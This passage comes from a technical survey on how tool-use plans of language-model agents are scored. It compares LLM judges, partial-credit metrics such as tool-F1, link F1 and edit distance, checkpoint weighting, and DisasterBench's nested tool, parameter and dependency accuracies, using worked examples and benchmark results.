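Plans that a judge accepts may not help the user much. In another experiment, GPT-4o wrote plans for 200 tasks from τ²-bench and revised them once after criticism from Gemini 3 Pro. The share of plans judged correct rose from 35.0% to 65.5%, but the average reward for the outcome rose only from 0.56 to 0.63. Mistakes in carrying out good plans may explain part of the difference. But Gemini 3 Pro is also the benchmark's main judge, so the revisions may have suited its preferences more than the task.

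### What AgentJudgeBench measures

Verma and colleagues tested judges on a much larger scale, with a scoring program in place of people. They generated 3,808 synthetic tasks whose calls form graphs of six shapes, had five models write plans for them, and collected 321,648 evaluations from six judges. Each judge gave a plan 0, 0.5 or 1 on four points: choice of tools, parameter structure, order, and coverage of the request. It did this once with the reference plan and once without. The program computed the same four marks from the reference plan. If p is the program's mark and ℓ the judge's, their alignment is

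1 − |p − ℓ|

which Verma and colleagues average over the four marks and all the plans.

On hard requests without a reference plan, alignment was between 77% and 82% for all six judges, regardless of their size. As requests got harder, alignment fell 1.5 times as fast without the reference plan as with it. Asking judges to reason first changed alignment by at most 0.3 points. Detailed instructions for each mark added 4.8 to 6.5 points for one pairing of judge and plan-writing model, but they helped a second pairing less and lowered its alignment on hard requests. The judges also agreed only moderately with each other. Even with the reference plan, their kappa was about 0.42, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

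A judge can have an alignment of 80% without being right four times out of five. For example, a useless judge that gave every plan full marks would have an alignment equal to the plans' average score, so it would reach 80% if the plans averaged 0.8.

The program also marks down some correct plans. Suppose a first call feeds two independent calls, and a fourth combines their results. Swapping the two middle calls makes the plan no worse, but the program compares tools position by position and gives the swapped plan 0.5 for order. A judge that correctly gives it 1 loses alignment. The program can also miss real errors, because it compares parameter names but not values. It would give the misrouted flood plan full marks on all four points, and a judge that marked the plan down for the wrong rainfall data would lose alignment.

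On 120 hard tasks, human annotators agreed with 92.7% of the program's marks, so the program's errors probably explain only part of the judges' shortfall. But which judge looks best depends on whether the judges are compared with the program or with people. With the reference plan available, QwQ-32B came closest to the program, while GPT-OSS-120B came closest to the human annotators.

The standard that judges are compared with also affects whether they should see the reference plan. Seeing it lowered GPT-5.4's alignment with the program by 1.5 points and Gemini-2.5-Pro's by 3.9. Verma and colleagues suggest that these judges rely on the plan too heavily. Or the plan may help them notice wrong values, which the program ignores. In the *Agent Planning Benchmark*, where people set the standard, seeing the reference plan raised Gemini 3 Pro's agreement with them by 11 points. Anyone who uses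 a judge should test both settings against human grades on their own tasks.

One way to limit a judge's errors is to use exact match first and send only the rejected plans to the judge. Suppose a model writes 75 correct plans out of 100, and exact match accepts 70 of them. The judge receives the other 5 correct plans and the 25 wrong ones. With Gemini 3 Pro's error rates from the table, it would accept nearly all of the 5 and between 3 and 4 of the 25. This would raise the score from 70%, which is 5 points too low, to about 78.5%, which is 3.5 points too high. If exact match had wrongly rejected only 2 plans, adding the judge would have made the score less accurate.

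## Partial credit for single steps

Even a grader that accepts every correct plan gives every wrong plan a 0. Partial credit for steps separates a nearly correct plan from an entirely wrong one. The formulas differ mainly in how they match the model's steps to those of the reference plan, and each leaves something out.

### The main formulas

The simplest formula is the share of steps right. If the reference plan has T steps,

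step score = (number of positions t at which ŝₜ = sₜ) / T

The wrong-tool plan scores 2/3. The padded plan scores 1, because its first three steps are right and the formula doesn't count the fourth. Dividing by the length of the longer plan instead would lower its score to 3/4. Because steps are compared by position, the score also depends on where the unnecessary call falls. If that call came first instead of last, the padded plan would score 0.

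Tool-F1 avoids this problem by ignoring positions. The wrong-tool plan shares two tools with the reference plan, and each plan has three tools, so precision, recall and F1 are all 2/3. The padded plan has a precision of 3/4 and a recall of 1, so its F1 is 6/7, or about 0.86. The misrouted plan has a perfect tool-F1, and so would a plan with the right three tools in reverse order.

F1 over dependency links applies the same formula to pairs of tools in which one feeds the other. The reference plan has two links, from the rain forecast to the converter and from the converter to the flood-depth tool. The wrong-tool plan has the first link, but its other link leads to the traffic tool, so it scores 1/2. The padded plan has both links and an extra one, so it scores 4/5. The misrouted plan scores 1/2 if the grader reads the links from the inputs, but 1 if it reads them from the dependency column.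 The mislabelled plan scores 1 when the links are read from the inputs and 1/2 when they are read from the dependency column. Link F1 ignores values that come straight from the user's request, such as the name of the radar file.

The longest common subsequence is the longest list of tools that appears in both plans in the same order, with gaps allowed. Dividing its length by the length of each plan gives precision and recall, which combine into an F1 score. The subsequence has two tools for the wrong-tool plan, giving an F1 of 2/3, and three for the padded plan, giving 6/7. For the reversed plan it has only one, so F1 falls to 1/3. But this score also penalises harmless changes of order. A correct four-step plan scores 3/4 if the model puts the Google lookup after the two Instagram lookups.

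Edit distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one plan into the other. Dividing it by the length of the longer plan gives the normalised edit distance. The wrong-tool plan needs one replacement in three steps (1/3), and the padded plan needs one deletion in four (1/4). Subtracting each distance from 1 gives scores of 2/3 and 3/4, where higher is better. Every edit counts the same, whether or not it affects the result.

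A grader can also count only the steps before the first mistake and divide by T, because steps built on a wrong result are unlikely to help. But this score penalizes early mistakes heavily. A nine-step plan with only the first step wrong scores 0, even if the other eight steps don't use its output.

| Score | What it compares | Misrouted plan | Wrong-tool plan | Padded plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
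| Share of steps right | all fields, by position | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1 |
| Tool-F1 | tool names, any order | 1 | 2/3 | 6/7 |
| Link F1 | links, read from the inputs | 1/2 | 1/2 | 4/5 |
| Longest common subsequence, as F1 | tool names, in order | 1 | 2/3 | 6/7 |
| 1 − normalised edit distance | tool names, in order | 1 | 2/3 | 3/4 |
| Correct opening stretch | all fields, up to the first mistake | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1 |

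The three scores that compare only tool names can't tell the misrouted plan from a perfect one.

### From dialogue systems to tool plans

Researchers on dialogue systems faced the same choice before language models called tools. A system that books restaurants keeps a list of slots for what the user wants, such as the area, the price range and the time. Slot accuracy is the share of slots with the right value. Joint goal accuracy is the share of conversation turns in which every slot is right. A system that gets one of 30 slots wrong at every turn has a slot accuracy of 97% and a joint goal accuracy of 0%.

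A poor system can also score high on slot accuracy, because most slots are empty at any given time. If the user has mentioned three of the 30 slots, a system that leaves all of them empty gets 90% right. Joint goal accuracy became the usual main measure in that field.

Shen, Song and colleagues (2023) introduced graph-based scores for tool plans in *TaskBench*. They connected tools whose inputs and outputs fit together, sampled small graphs from this network and had GPT-4 write a request for each one. DisasterBench's tasks began in much the same way. TaskBench has 17,331 samples and scores tool selection with F1 over the graph's nodes (the tools), F1 over its edges (the links between them) and normalised edit distance. Edge F1 was generally about 20% lower than node F1, so the links were harder to get right than the tools.

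The meaning of a link depends on the set of tools. In two of TaskBench's three domains, a link joins one tool's output to another tool that can use it as input. In the third, which covers everyday services such as web search and shopping, a link mostly records which call comes first. Any of that domain's 40 tools may follow any other, which gives 1,560 possible links. A low edge F1 there may therefore reflect a different order of calls rather than a mistake in passing data.

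T-Eval, a benchmark from the same year, also takes the order of the calls into account. Chen, Du and colleagues (2023), in *T-Eval*, pair the model's calls with the reference calls by similarity of meaning, which a small language model computes:

similarity = 0.75 × (similarity of tool names) + 0.25 × (similarity of arguments)

Two calls can be paired if the result is above 0.7. The grader then finds the longest increasing subsequence, which is the longest list of paired calls in the right order, and turns its length into an F1 score. Two calls to the same tool reach 0.75 on the name alone, so they can be paired even if their arguments have nothing in common, and the misrouted flood plan would get full marks. A call to the wrong tool can also be paired if its arguments are identical to the reference and its name has a similarity above 0.6.

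Even such a lenient score depends on the output format. LLaMA2-7B, a small model, had a plan score of 47.0 when it wrote one call per line in plain text, but only 9.1 when it had to write JSON.

*ToolLIFT* (You, Luo and colleagues, 2026) still uses the graph-based scores, reporting node F1 and link F1 for a method that first plans which kinds of function a task needs and then picks a tool for each. It also reports accuracy, the share of plans with correct calls and arguments. A program decides the clear cases, and a language model judges those that differ mainly in an argument's value. Because the check ignores extra calls, the padded flood plan would pass.

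Their link F1 is 1 when neither plan has any links, which is reasonable for one task but can distort an average. On the benchmark ToolAlpaca, an older method called ToolNet had a tool-F1 of 30.41 out of 100 and a link F1 of 50.97 with one of the two models. A method that often picks the wrong tools can hardly be better at linking them, so many tasks probably had no links to find.

### Checkpoints and their weights

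For long tasks, many benchmarks score intermediate results, called checkpoints, instead of individual steps. An agent can then take any route between checkpoints, but someone has to decide how much weight each checkpoint gets. *The Agent's First Day* (2026), a benchmark of workplace tasks, gives every checkpoint in a task equal weight and averages the share of checkpoints completed over all tasks.

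Equal weights are also a choice, as a benchmark for web agents shows. *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (2026) divides each checkpoint into smaller checks and defines three partial scores. Suppose a task has two checkpoints, and the agent passes the only check in the first and one of the four checks in the second.

- The share of checkpoints passed in full is 1/2.
- The average of the shares within each checkpoint is (1 + 1/4) / 2 = 0.625.
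- The share of all checks passed is 2/5.

The same work scores 0.4, 0.5 or 0.625, depending on the metric. The benchmark presents the share of checkpoints passed in full as the strictest of the three metrics, but in this example the share of all checks passed is lower.

A benchmark can also make some checks compulsory. *CAP* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work across several websites, divides checks into critical and non-critical ones and combines them by a rule called "gate-then-average". A group of checks earns credit only if its critical checks pass. If running the flood-depth tool were a critical check for the whole flood task, the wrong-tool plan would score 0 and the padded plan would keep its credit. These scores match the harm from each plan more closely than a plain average does, but only because the designer decided in advance which step matters most.

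Xu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *TheAgentCompany*, reserve half the score for full completion. Their 175 tasks take place in a simulated software company, and each checkpoint is worth a number of points that reflects its importance. The score for a task is

0.5 × (points earned / points available) + 0.5 × (1 if the agent passes every checkpoint, otherwise 0)

An agent with 9 of 10 points gets 0.45, and the last point takes it to 1. No unfinished task can reach 0.5.

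The best model in their tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 30.3% of the tasks and had an average score of 39.3%. It therefore earned an average of 48.3% of the points per task (2 × 39.3 − 30.3), and about 26% on the tasks it didn't complete. Most of its failures were thus not near misses, which isn't obvious from either published figure.

Current benchmarks treat unfinished work differently. *AgentTime* (2026), a study of whether agents can control their own running time, lists the scoring rules of the benchmarks it draws on. AppWorld gives 1 if every test of the final state passes and 0 otherwise. OSWorld 2.0 gives weighted credit for checkpoints but also counts a task as complete only if the agent meets all of them. PaperBench has a weighted list of checks and no pass mark. A score of 60% could therefore mean that an agent completed six in ten tasks on AppWorld but fully completed none on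 PaperBench.

### How the choice of score can reverse a ranking

Suppose two models attempt ten tasks with five steps each. Model X gets four of the five steps right in every task. Model Y gets every step right in six tasks and every step wrong in the other four.

| | Step score | Exact match |
|---|---|---|
| Model X | 0.8 | 0 |
| Model Y | 0.6 | 0.6 |

X has the higher step score because it makes 10 mistakes and Y makes 20. But X's mistakes are spread over all ten tasks, while Y's fall in only four. If software runs the plans unattended, Y is clearly the better choice. X could be more useful to someone who checks every plan anyway and can quickly repair one bad step.

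TheAgentCompany's formula puts Y ahead, 0.6 to 0.4. If a share w of the score is reserved for full completion, X gets 0.8 × (1 − w) and Y gets 0.6, so Y leads whenever w is above 1/4. A weight that puts Y ahead here may not favor the same kind of model in another pair. If Y solved only three tasks in ten, X would lead again under TheAgentCompany's formula, 0.4 to 0.3.

Such reversals also happen in practice. You and colleagues compared ToolLIFT with five other methods on Seal-Tools, a benchmark whose tasks need several tools and sometimes nest one call inside another. These are the results with the model Llama-3.1-8B, all out of 100:

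| Method | Tool-F1 | Link F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToolLIFT | 98.68 | 64.80 | 56.63 |
| ToolRL | 96.38 | 61.56 | 53.41 |
| ToolNet | 92.61 | 3.42 | 0.54 |
| GTool | 92.49 | 54.83 | 43.37 |
| DFSDT | 85.70 | 4.64 | 1.25 |
| Tool-Planner | 73.23 | 17.46 | 11.29 |

ToolNet comes third on tool-F1 and last on accuracy. Tool-Planner comes last on tool-F1 but produced about twenty times as many correct plans as ToolNet. GTool and ToolNet have almost the same tool-F1, but their accuracy differs by 43 points.

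Link F1 ranks the six methods in the same order as accuracy here, and also on Seal-Tools with the other model, Qwen2.5-7B. It is less reliable elsewhere. On TaskBench's everyday services, DFSDT with Qwen had the lowest link F1 of the six methods but the fourth-highest accuracy. If a benchmark can publish only one partial score, these results favour scoring links over scoring tool names, at least for tasks in which some calls use the output of others.

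### Partial match, full match and right answers on NESTFUL

*NESTFUL* (Basu, Abdelaziz and colleagues, 2024) contains more than 1,800 tasks, mostly mathematical word problems, in which later calls use the outputs of earlier ones. Every tool can be run, so partial and full credit can be compared with whether the plan works. Partial match credits individual calls with the right name and arguments, and full match requires the whole sequence to match. The win rate is the share of tasks in which the model's calls run and produce the right answer.

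*Looped Language Models Improve Compositional Tool Calling* (Popescu, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Liò, 2026) ran the benchmark on newer but small models. The first five rows below are from Basu and colleagues, who gave the models three worked examples, and the last four are from Popescu and colleagues.

| Model | Tool-F1 | Partial match | Full match | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 74% | 38% | 28% | 60% |
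| DeepSeek-V3 | 69% | 37% | 29% | 60% |
| Hammer2.0-7b | 61% | 29% | 22% | 25% |
| xLAM-8x22b | 50% | 25% | 17% | 6% |
| ToolACE-8B | 50% | 13% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 97.9% | 32.9% | 24.6% | 34.5% |
| Ouro-2.6B, fine-tuned | 92.2% | 29.5% | 20.4% | 37.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, instruction-tuned | 92.9% | 16.0% | 3.3% | 6.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, fine-tuned | 45.8% | 15.6% | 0.1% | 6.3% |

GPT-4o reached the right answer in 60% of the tasks but matched the reference plan in only 28%, so in at least 32% of the tasks its plan worked without a full match. Its partial match score of 38% closes only part of this gap, because partial match also compares each call with the reference. A model that solves the problem in a different way loses credit for its steps as well as its plan, so partial credit does not fix the false rejections of exact match.

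For xLAM-8x22b, the full-match score is almost three times the win rate. This is odd, since a plan identical to the reference should produce the reference answer. The full-match comparison presumably ignores something the plan needs to run, such as the labels that later calls use to refer to earlier outputs.

The scores also rank models differently. With one worked example instead of three, ToolACE-8B had a higher partial match than the much larger Llama-3.1-405B, 13% against 8%. But ToolACE-8B had no full matches and no right answers, while the Llama model had 3% full matches and 10% right answers. In the 2026 results, Qwen3-8B scored higher than the fine-tuned Ouro-2.6B on every measure that compares plans, but had a lower win rate. Llama-3.2-3B had twice the tool-F1 of the fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, but both solved about 6% of the tasks.

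### Seeing progress when exact match is near zero

The best argument for partial credit is that exact match can barely distinguish between models that almost never get a whole plan right. In *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), a small model's exact match on NESTFUL was 0.0% before training and 0.1% after training on raw examples, while its tool-F1 went from 0.39 to 0.41. A version trained on cleaned examples had a tool-F1 of 0.52, and the share of calls with matching arguments rose from 15.3% to 17.3%. Without partial scores, the benefit of the cleaned data would have been hard to detect. Partial credit is attractive as a training reward for the same reason.

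The higher tool-F1 reflects better tool choice, but it doesn't mean the model was close to solving the tasks. NESTFUL's tasks require passing the result of one call to the next. None of the versions did this often, because their training examples had taught them to refer only to identifiers and addresses, not to computed values.

Partial credit can also show where agents get stuck. *Grounded Checklist Partial Credit for Agent Skill Trajectories* (2026) argues that success in the final state reveals little about partial progress, and points to AgentBoard, an earlier benchmark that reports a progress rate over hand-written subgoals alongside the success rate. If one agent fails a ten-step task at the first step and another fails at the last, their developers probably need to fix different things. Results for each checkpoint are more useful here than their average, which is 50% both for an agent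 that always stops halfway and for one that completes half its tasks and makes no progress on the rest.

### Credit for useless fragments

The main argument against partial credit is that part of a plan is often worth nothing to the user. The wrong-tool plan earns 2/3 on most of the scores above, but the user never learns how deep the water will be. T-Eval's instruction-following test gives credit for even less. It awards half a point for a call in the right format and the other half for the share of correct parameters, so a well-formed call with every parameter wrong scores 0.5.

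A model can score high on individual steps and still fail almost completely. *Agent-X* (Ashraf, Saqib and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models on 828 tasks with images, videos and text, and used GPT-4o to grade both tool use at each step and the final answer. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 0.84 for correct tool use, the second-highest result, but only 0.04 for final answers, the lowest. The best model, o4-mini, scored 0.89 for tool use and 0.45 for final answers. Formatting may explain much of Gemini's result, since invalid JSON in the arguments made up 44.5% of its recorded errors, but the step score did not reflect the failure, whatever its cause.

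Confusion is most likely when a partial-credit score is named as if it measured full completion. In *CIPO*, Li, Wan and colleagues (2026) train small models to choose between single tools and ready-made sequences of tools. They report an average "task success rate" of 36.48% across three benchmarks and two models. A language model judged each attempt as "yes", "partial" or "no", and the rate counts "yes" and "partial" equally as successes.

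The threshold for "partial" is low. The judge gives marks from 0 to 10, and anything from 4 up to 7 is partial. Under its instructions, a 3 or 4 fits an agent that calls only a few relevant tools and misses core steps, so such an attempt can count as a success. The judge is also instructed to be tolerant of small models and not to mark down tool errors if the choice of tool and arguments was reasonable.

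Li and colleagues state this definition and report two stricter checks. The average was 27.68% when only "yes" counted, but a different judge, GPT-4o, did the grading, so the change of rule may not explain the whole drop. On Toolathlon, one of the three benchmarks, they also ran the original programs that check the final state of the environment. The success rate under that check was 25.17%, compared with an average of 35.7% under the lenient rule.

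The lenient rule did not change the ranking in this case. CIPO came first among four training methods on all three measures, leading the next best by 7.2 points under the lenient rule, 6.3 when only "yes" counted, and 7.5 in the Toolathlon check. However, the 36.48% figure overstates how often the agents finish their tasks.

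## Tool, parameter and dependency accuracy, and which implies which

DisasterBench also gives partial credit, by scoring a plan's tools, parameters and dependencies separately. Chen and colleagues defined these scores so that passing one can guarantee passing another. A plan that passes on parameters, for example, always passes on tools. These guarantees let a reader subtract one score from another or work out limits on an unpublished score. Many benchmarks have scores with similar names but without these guarantees.

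### Four verdicts on a whole plan

A step in DisasterBench has six fields: its number, tool, inputs, outputs, dependency, and the outputs taken from the earlier step. Let same(field) mean that a field agrees with the reference plan at every step. If the two plans differ in length, all four scores are 0. Otherwise:

Tool = 1 if same(number) and same(tool)

Param = 1 if Tool = 1 and same(inputs) and same(outputs)

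Dep = 1 if Tool = 1 and same(dependency) and same(outputs taken)

EM = 1 if Param = 1 and Dep = 1

Each score is 0 if its condition fails. Averaging the scores over the 233 tasks gives Tool Accuracy, Parameter Accuracy, Dependency Accuracy and the exact-match (EM) score. Param covers the first four fields and Dep covers the first two and the last two, so a plan that passes both has all six fields right. This version of EM is therefore equivalent to the earlier one, which compared whole steps.

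Each score is pass or fail for the whole plan, so a plan can earn credit for getting one aspect right throughout, such as its tools, but not for getting individual steps right. If the only error in a nine-step plan is a wrong file name in the last step, the plan passes on tools and dependencies but fails on parameters and exact match. If the last step has the wrong tool instead, the plan fails on all four scores.

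Tool Accuracy can understate how well a model chooses tools because it requires the plan to have the right length. A plan that includes every necessary tool and then adds one more call gets no credit. Plans with an extra or missing step score 0 on both Tool Accuracy and exact match, so the difference between the two metrics doesn't include these failures.

These are the verdicts on the four faulty flood plans:

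| Plan | Tool | Param | Dep | EM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrouted (wrong input at step 2) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Mislabelled (wrong dependency entry at step 2) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong-tool (traffic tool at step 2) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Padded (unnecessary step 3) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The wrong-tool plan gets 0 for dependencies even though its dependency entries are identical to the reference plan's. If Chen and colleagues had scored those entries on their own, the plan would have passed on dependencies. Because they require the right tools first, Dependency Accuracy doesn't measure whether a model links steps well after choosing a wrong tool. But the requirement also means that the difference between Tool Accuracy and Dependency Accuracy is exactly the share of tasks in which the tools are right and the links are wrong.

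### The diamond of implications

The four scores, as defined, form a diamond. A line between two scores means that any plan passing the upper one also passes the lower one.

```
                 Exact match
                /           \
 Parameter Accuracy     Dependency Accuracy
                \           /
                Tool Accuracy
```

The proof takes only a few lines.

- **Parameters imply tools.** Param = 1 requires Tool = 1 by definition.
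- **Dependencies imply tools.** Dep = 1 also requires Tool = 1.
- **Exact match is the same as passing both.** EM is 1 when Param and Dep are both 1, and only then. It follows that EM = 1 also guarantees Tool = 1.
- **Parameters don't imply dependencies.** The mislabelled plan has Param = 1 and Dep = 0.
- **Dependencies don't imply parameters.** The misrouted plan has Dep = 1 and Param = 0.

None of the implications holds in reverse. The two middle counterexamples both have the right tools but fail exact match, so Tool = 1 doesn't guarantee any of the stricter scores. The extreme case is the program that had every correct tool sequence but filled in the parameters at random.

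### Limits on the averages

An implication that holds for every task also holds for the averages. Neither Parameter Accuracy nor Dependency Accuracy can exceed Tool Accuracy, and exact match can't exceed the smaller of the two. To find a lower limit, divide the plans with the right tools into four groups:

| Parameters | Dependencies | Share of all tasks |
|---|---|---|
| right | right | EM |
| right | wrong | Param − EM |
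| wrong | right | Dep − EM |
| wrong | wrong | Tool − Param − Dep + EM |

The four shares add up to Tool. The last one can't be negative, which gives the lower limit:

Param + Dep − Tool ≤ EM ≤ the smaller of Param and Dep

If the left side is negative, the lower limit is 0.

Suppose a model attempts 200 tasks. Its plans have the right tools in 140 (70%), the right tools and parameters in 110 (55%), and the right tools and dependencies in 120 (60%). Exact match must then be between 45% (90 tasks) and 55% (110 tasks). It is 55 + 60 − 70 = 45% if no plan with the right tools gets both parameters and dependencies wrong. It is 55% if every plan with the right tools and parameters also has the right dependencies.

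If exact match is 52% (104 tasks), then based on the table, 6 of the other 36 plans with the right tools are wrong only in their dependencies, 16 only in their parameters, and 14 in both.

If parameter and dependency mistakes were independent among the plans with the right tools, exact match would be 0.55 × 0.60 / 0.70, or about 47%. The division by tool accuracy (0.70) is needed because parameter and dependency accuracy both already require the right tools, so multiplying them alone counts tool errors twice. That product is 0.55 × 0.60 = 33%, which is impossible because it is below the lower limit.

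The limits apply only to scores from the same plans. In DisasterBench, Llama-3.1-8B had an exact match of 28.33% when it used a tree search, which is higher than its Tool Accuracy of 24.03% when it wrote its plans directly. These scores come from different runs, and Tool Accuracy in the tree-search run was 42.06%.

Chen and colleagues define all four scores but publish averages only for Tool Accuracy and exact match. Given the inequalities, Parameter Accuracy and Dependency Accuracy must each lie between those two averages, and their sum can't exceed the sum of the two averages. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's best run has a Tool Accuracy of 82.40% and an exact match of 73.39%, so if its Dependency Accuracy were 80%, its Parameter Accuracy could be at most 75.79%.

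### One link, several fields

Chen and colleagues describe parameters and dependencies as disjoint dimensions of a plan, which allows failures in each to be diagnosed independently. The fields are separate, but their contents overlap. When an input comes from an earlier step, the model writes that step's number in the input's placeholder, in the dependency field and in the field for outputs taken. It also writes the output's name in both the placeholder and the field for outputs taken.

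A model that mistook the unconverted forecast for the flood tool's correct input would probably write "step 0" in all three places, unlike in the misrouted plan. Its plan would have 15 of 18 fields right and fail on both parameters and dependencies. A reader of the scores might infer two weaknesses, one in filling in inputs and another in linking steps, when the model made a single mistake.

A different output name can also fail both the parameters and the dependencies. Suppose a model calls the output of step 0 `forecast` instead of `rain_forecast` and uses the new name consistently. The parameters fail because the output field of step 0 is wrong, and so do the dependencies, because step 1 lists the wrong name in the field for outputs taken from step 0.

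Some mistakes affect only the parameters. One is using the wrong radar file in step 0, because the file comes from the user and doesn't appear in any dependency entry. Another is giving an input the wrong name but taking its value from the right source.

It's much harder to get only the dependencies wrong. The dependency fields contain nothing that can't be worked out from the placeholders in the inputs. If a plan doesn't contradict itself, and neither does the reference plan, matching inputs guarantee matching dependencies. Param = 1 then implies Dep = 1, and the diamond becomes a chain:

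EM = Param ⇒ Dep ⇒ Tool

The mislabelled plan is an exception to this chain of implications only because its entries contradict each other. In the follow-up study on the same benchmark, the grader rebuilds each plan's dependency entries from its inputs, so the two always agree. If the reference plans are also consistent, Parameter Accuracy and exact match should be identical in that study.

The contradiction is rare in the original DisasterBench results. Chen and colleagues record the earliest mistake in each failed plan, and within a step they check inputs and outputs before dependencies. If a plan has the right parameters but the wrong dependencies, its first error must therefore be a dependency mistake. Dependency mistakes come first in fewer than 1% of the 8,523 failures, so Parameter Accuracy, averaged over all 70 combinations of model and method, is less than half a percentage point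 above exact match.

In Gemini's best run, none of the failures began with a dependency mistake. Its Parameter Accuracy must be 73.39%, the same as its exact match. Its Dependency Accuracy could be anywhere from 73.39% to 82.40%. Of these two unpublished averages, Dependency Accuracy would be more useful, because it would show how many of the 21 plans that had the right tools but failed exact match had wrong links, and how many had only other parameter errors.

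One way to reduce the overlap is to record where each input comes from separately from its value. In the ToolLIFT paper, You et al. classify the source of each required argument as either a value given in the context or the output of an earlier call. Their source error rate is the share of arguments with the wrong source, counted only in plans with the right tools. A model that supplied its own rainfall figure instead of using the converted forecast would make a source error. If it used the wrong radar file, the source would be right and only the value would be wrong.

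### Other ways to nest the checks

*PluginEval* (Xu, Julius and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 3,000 test cases in Chinese, arranges the checks in a chain. The model must first decide whether a request needs a tool, then whether a particular plugin suits it, and finally either write a valid call or recognise that the request lacks necessary information. An error in an earlier decision makes the later ones irrelevant. Three separate yes-or-no decisions would have eight possible outcomes, but the chain allows only four: no tool needed, wrong plugin, too little information, and a valid call.

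The judge, GPT-5.2, follows a similar order. It matches the tools by name, sets aside pairs in which either call has no arguments, and compares the meaning of the arguments in the remaining pairs. A call to the wrong tool therefore never counts as a parameter error. The misrouted flood plan would fail on parameters, as it does in DisasterBench. The padded plan would pass, because a request succeeds if the plan calls every required tool with the right arguments.

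Each failed request gets only one label, so a model that misses many calls can appear better at parameters than it is. GPT-5.4 had the lowest rate of parameter errors among the five models, 17.08% of the requests that needed a call, but it also had the most missed calls, 33.72%. If missed calls take precedence, as the order of the checks suggests, only the remaining 66.28% were checked for parameter errors, and about 26% of those had one. Claude Opus 4.6 had a higher overall rate of parameter errors, 18.45%, but it missed fewer calls, so the corresponding share was about 21%.

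A design can also nest some checks and leave others independent. *ParaAgent* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a training reward that first requires a plan to list only tools the agent has found. A plan that meets this requirement can earn separate credit for its dependencies and for the order of its calls. This resembles the lower half of the DisasterBench diamond, where two independent checks share one prerequisite.

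### When tool and parameter scores do not nest

One average is guaranteed to be no higher than another only if both cover the same items, both divide by the same total, and the first counts an item as correct only when the second does too. Many pairs of parameter and tool scores fail at least one of these conditions, in which case the parameter score can be higher than the tool score.

This happened in *m&m's*, where Ma and colleagues report that GPT-4 scored 88.46 on tool-F1 and 89.81 on argname-F1. Llama-3-70B had a wider gap, 78.73 against 84.97. Argname-F1 was higher than tool-F1 for eight of the nine models in the main comparison.

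The result is surprising because each item in the argument comparison also contains the tool's name. If a plan used each tool once and each call counted as one item, a match on arguments would require a match on the tool, so argname-F1 couldn't be higher than the tool score. The difference probably comes from how the program counts or averages the items, which the published definition doesn't fully specify.

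Counting each argument as its own item could make the F1 for arguments higher than tool-F1. Suppose the reference plan uses a tool that answers questions about images, with the arguments `image` and `question`, and then a summariser with the argument `text`. A model gets the first call right but uses a text generator in place of the summariser. One of its two tools is right, so tool-F1 is 1/2. Two of its three pairs of tool and argument name are right, so the F1 for arguments is 2/3. The F1 for arguments is higher because the correct call has more arguments than the wrong one, not because the model handled arguments better than tools.

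Ma and colleagues also scored whole plans on the same benchmark, counting those with the right sequence of tools and those that had the right argument names as well. Every plan in the second group is also in the first. Gemini-pro scored 41.84% and 40.48% on these two measures, while its F1 scores in the same set-up were 69.38 for tools and 73.37 for argument names. Only the whole-plan scores can show how often a plan had the right tools but the wrong argument names. GPT-4's two whole-plan scores were identical, so all its plans with the right tools also had the right argument names.

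TaskBench's parameter scores also count different items from its tool score. TaskBench calculates one F1 over pairs of a task and a parameter name, and another over triples that add the value. A correct triple always contains a correct pair, so these two scores can sensibly be compared. Neither can safely be subtracted from an F1 over tools, because a tool with four parameters counts once in the tool score and four times in each parameter score.

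Scores can also have different denominators. *When Does an ASR Error Matter?* (2026), a study of how speech-recognition errors affect voice agents, defines tool accuracy as the share of requests needing a call for which the model names the right tool. Its argument score is the share of those correctly named calls that also have the right arguments. If 100 requests need a call, the model names the right tool in 70, and 63 of those calls also have the right arguments, then tool accuracy is 70% and the argument score is 90%. But only 63% of the requests got a fully correct call, which is the product of the two scores.

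The study's main score, joint accuracy, also covers requests that need no call. If there are another 100 of these and the model correctly makes no call in 95, its joint accuracy is (63 + 95) / 200 = 79%. That is 9 points higher than its score for naming the right tool, even though joint accuracy requires getting everything right, because the two scores cover different requests. To avoid confusion, the study also defines separate accuracies for calls and for no-call requests.

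A similar problem arises with the formulas in *AI Agent Systems* (2026), a survey of how such systems work and how to evaluate them. Its tool score divides by the number of steps in the tasks, while its argument score divides by the number of calls the model makes. Suppose a task has four steps, and the model makes two perfect calls and stops. If the missing steps count as wrong, the tool score is 50% and the argument score is 100%. A model could raise its argument score by leaving out the calls it is likely to get wrong.

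Other graders deliberately score each aspect independently. *Agent Seer* (2026), a method for generating test scenarios from specifications, has a language model mark four aspects of tool use: whether a tool was necessary, which tools the agent chose, their order, and their arguments. The score for a turn of the conversation is the unweighted average of these marks. An agent that gets 0 for its choice of tools and 1 for everything else scores 0.75, whereas in DisasterBench a wrong tool brings every score to 0. If the turn has only one call, the average leaves out order, and the same agent scores 2/3.

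However, *Agent Seer* does nest the checks within its argument score, which averages six marks for completeness, name, value, type, format and relevance. If a parameter's name is wrong, the judge must also give no marks for its value, type and format, so the score is at most 2/6. If the value is wrong, the judge must also give no marks for type, format and relevance, so the maximum is again 2/6. These penalties depend on the judge following its instructions, whereas DisasterBench's definitions guarantee that a plan with a wrong tool fails the parameter check.

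## How far tool accuracy exceeds plan correctness

In DisasterBench, every plan that is an exact match also counts as correct under Tool Accuracy, so subtracting the exact-match score from Tool Accuracy gives the share of tasks in which a model chose all the right tools but still wrote a wrong plan. Chen and colleagues call this difference the semantic-execution gap. It averages about 8 percentage points but is more than 22 for one model. Scores that compare tools more loosely than Tool Accuracy does can overstate plan correctness by much more.

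### The gap in DisasterBench

Chen and colleagues ran 14 models in March and April 2026, from Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview down to the small Ministral-3B. Developers have released stronger models since. Each model attempted all 233 tasks, choosing from the same 26 tools, with five prompting methods:

- **Direct prompting** asks for the plan and nothing else.
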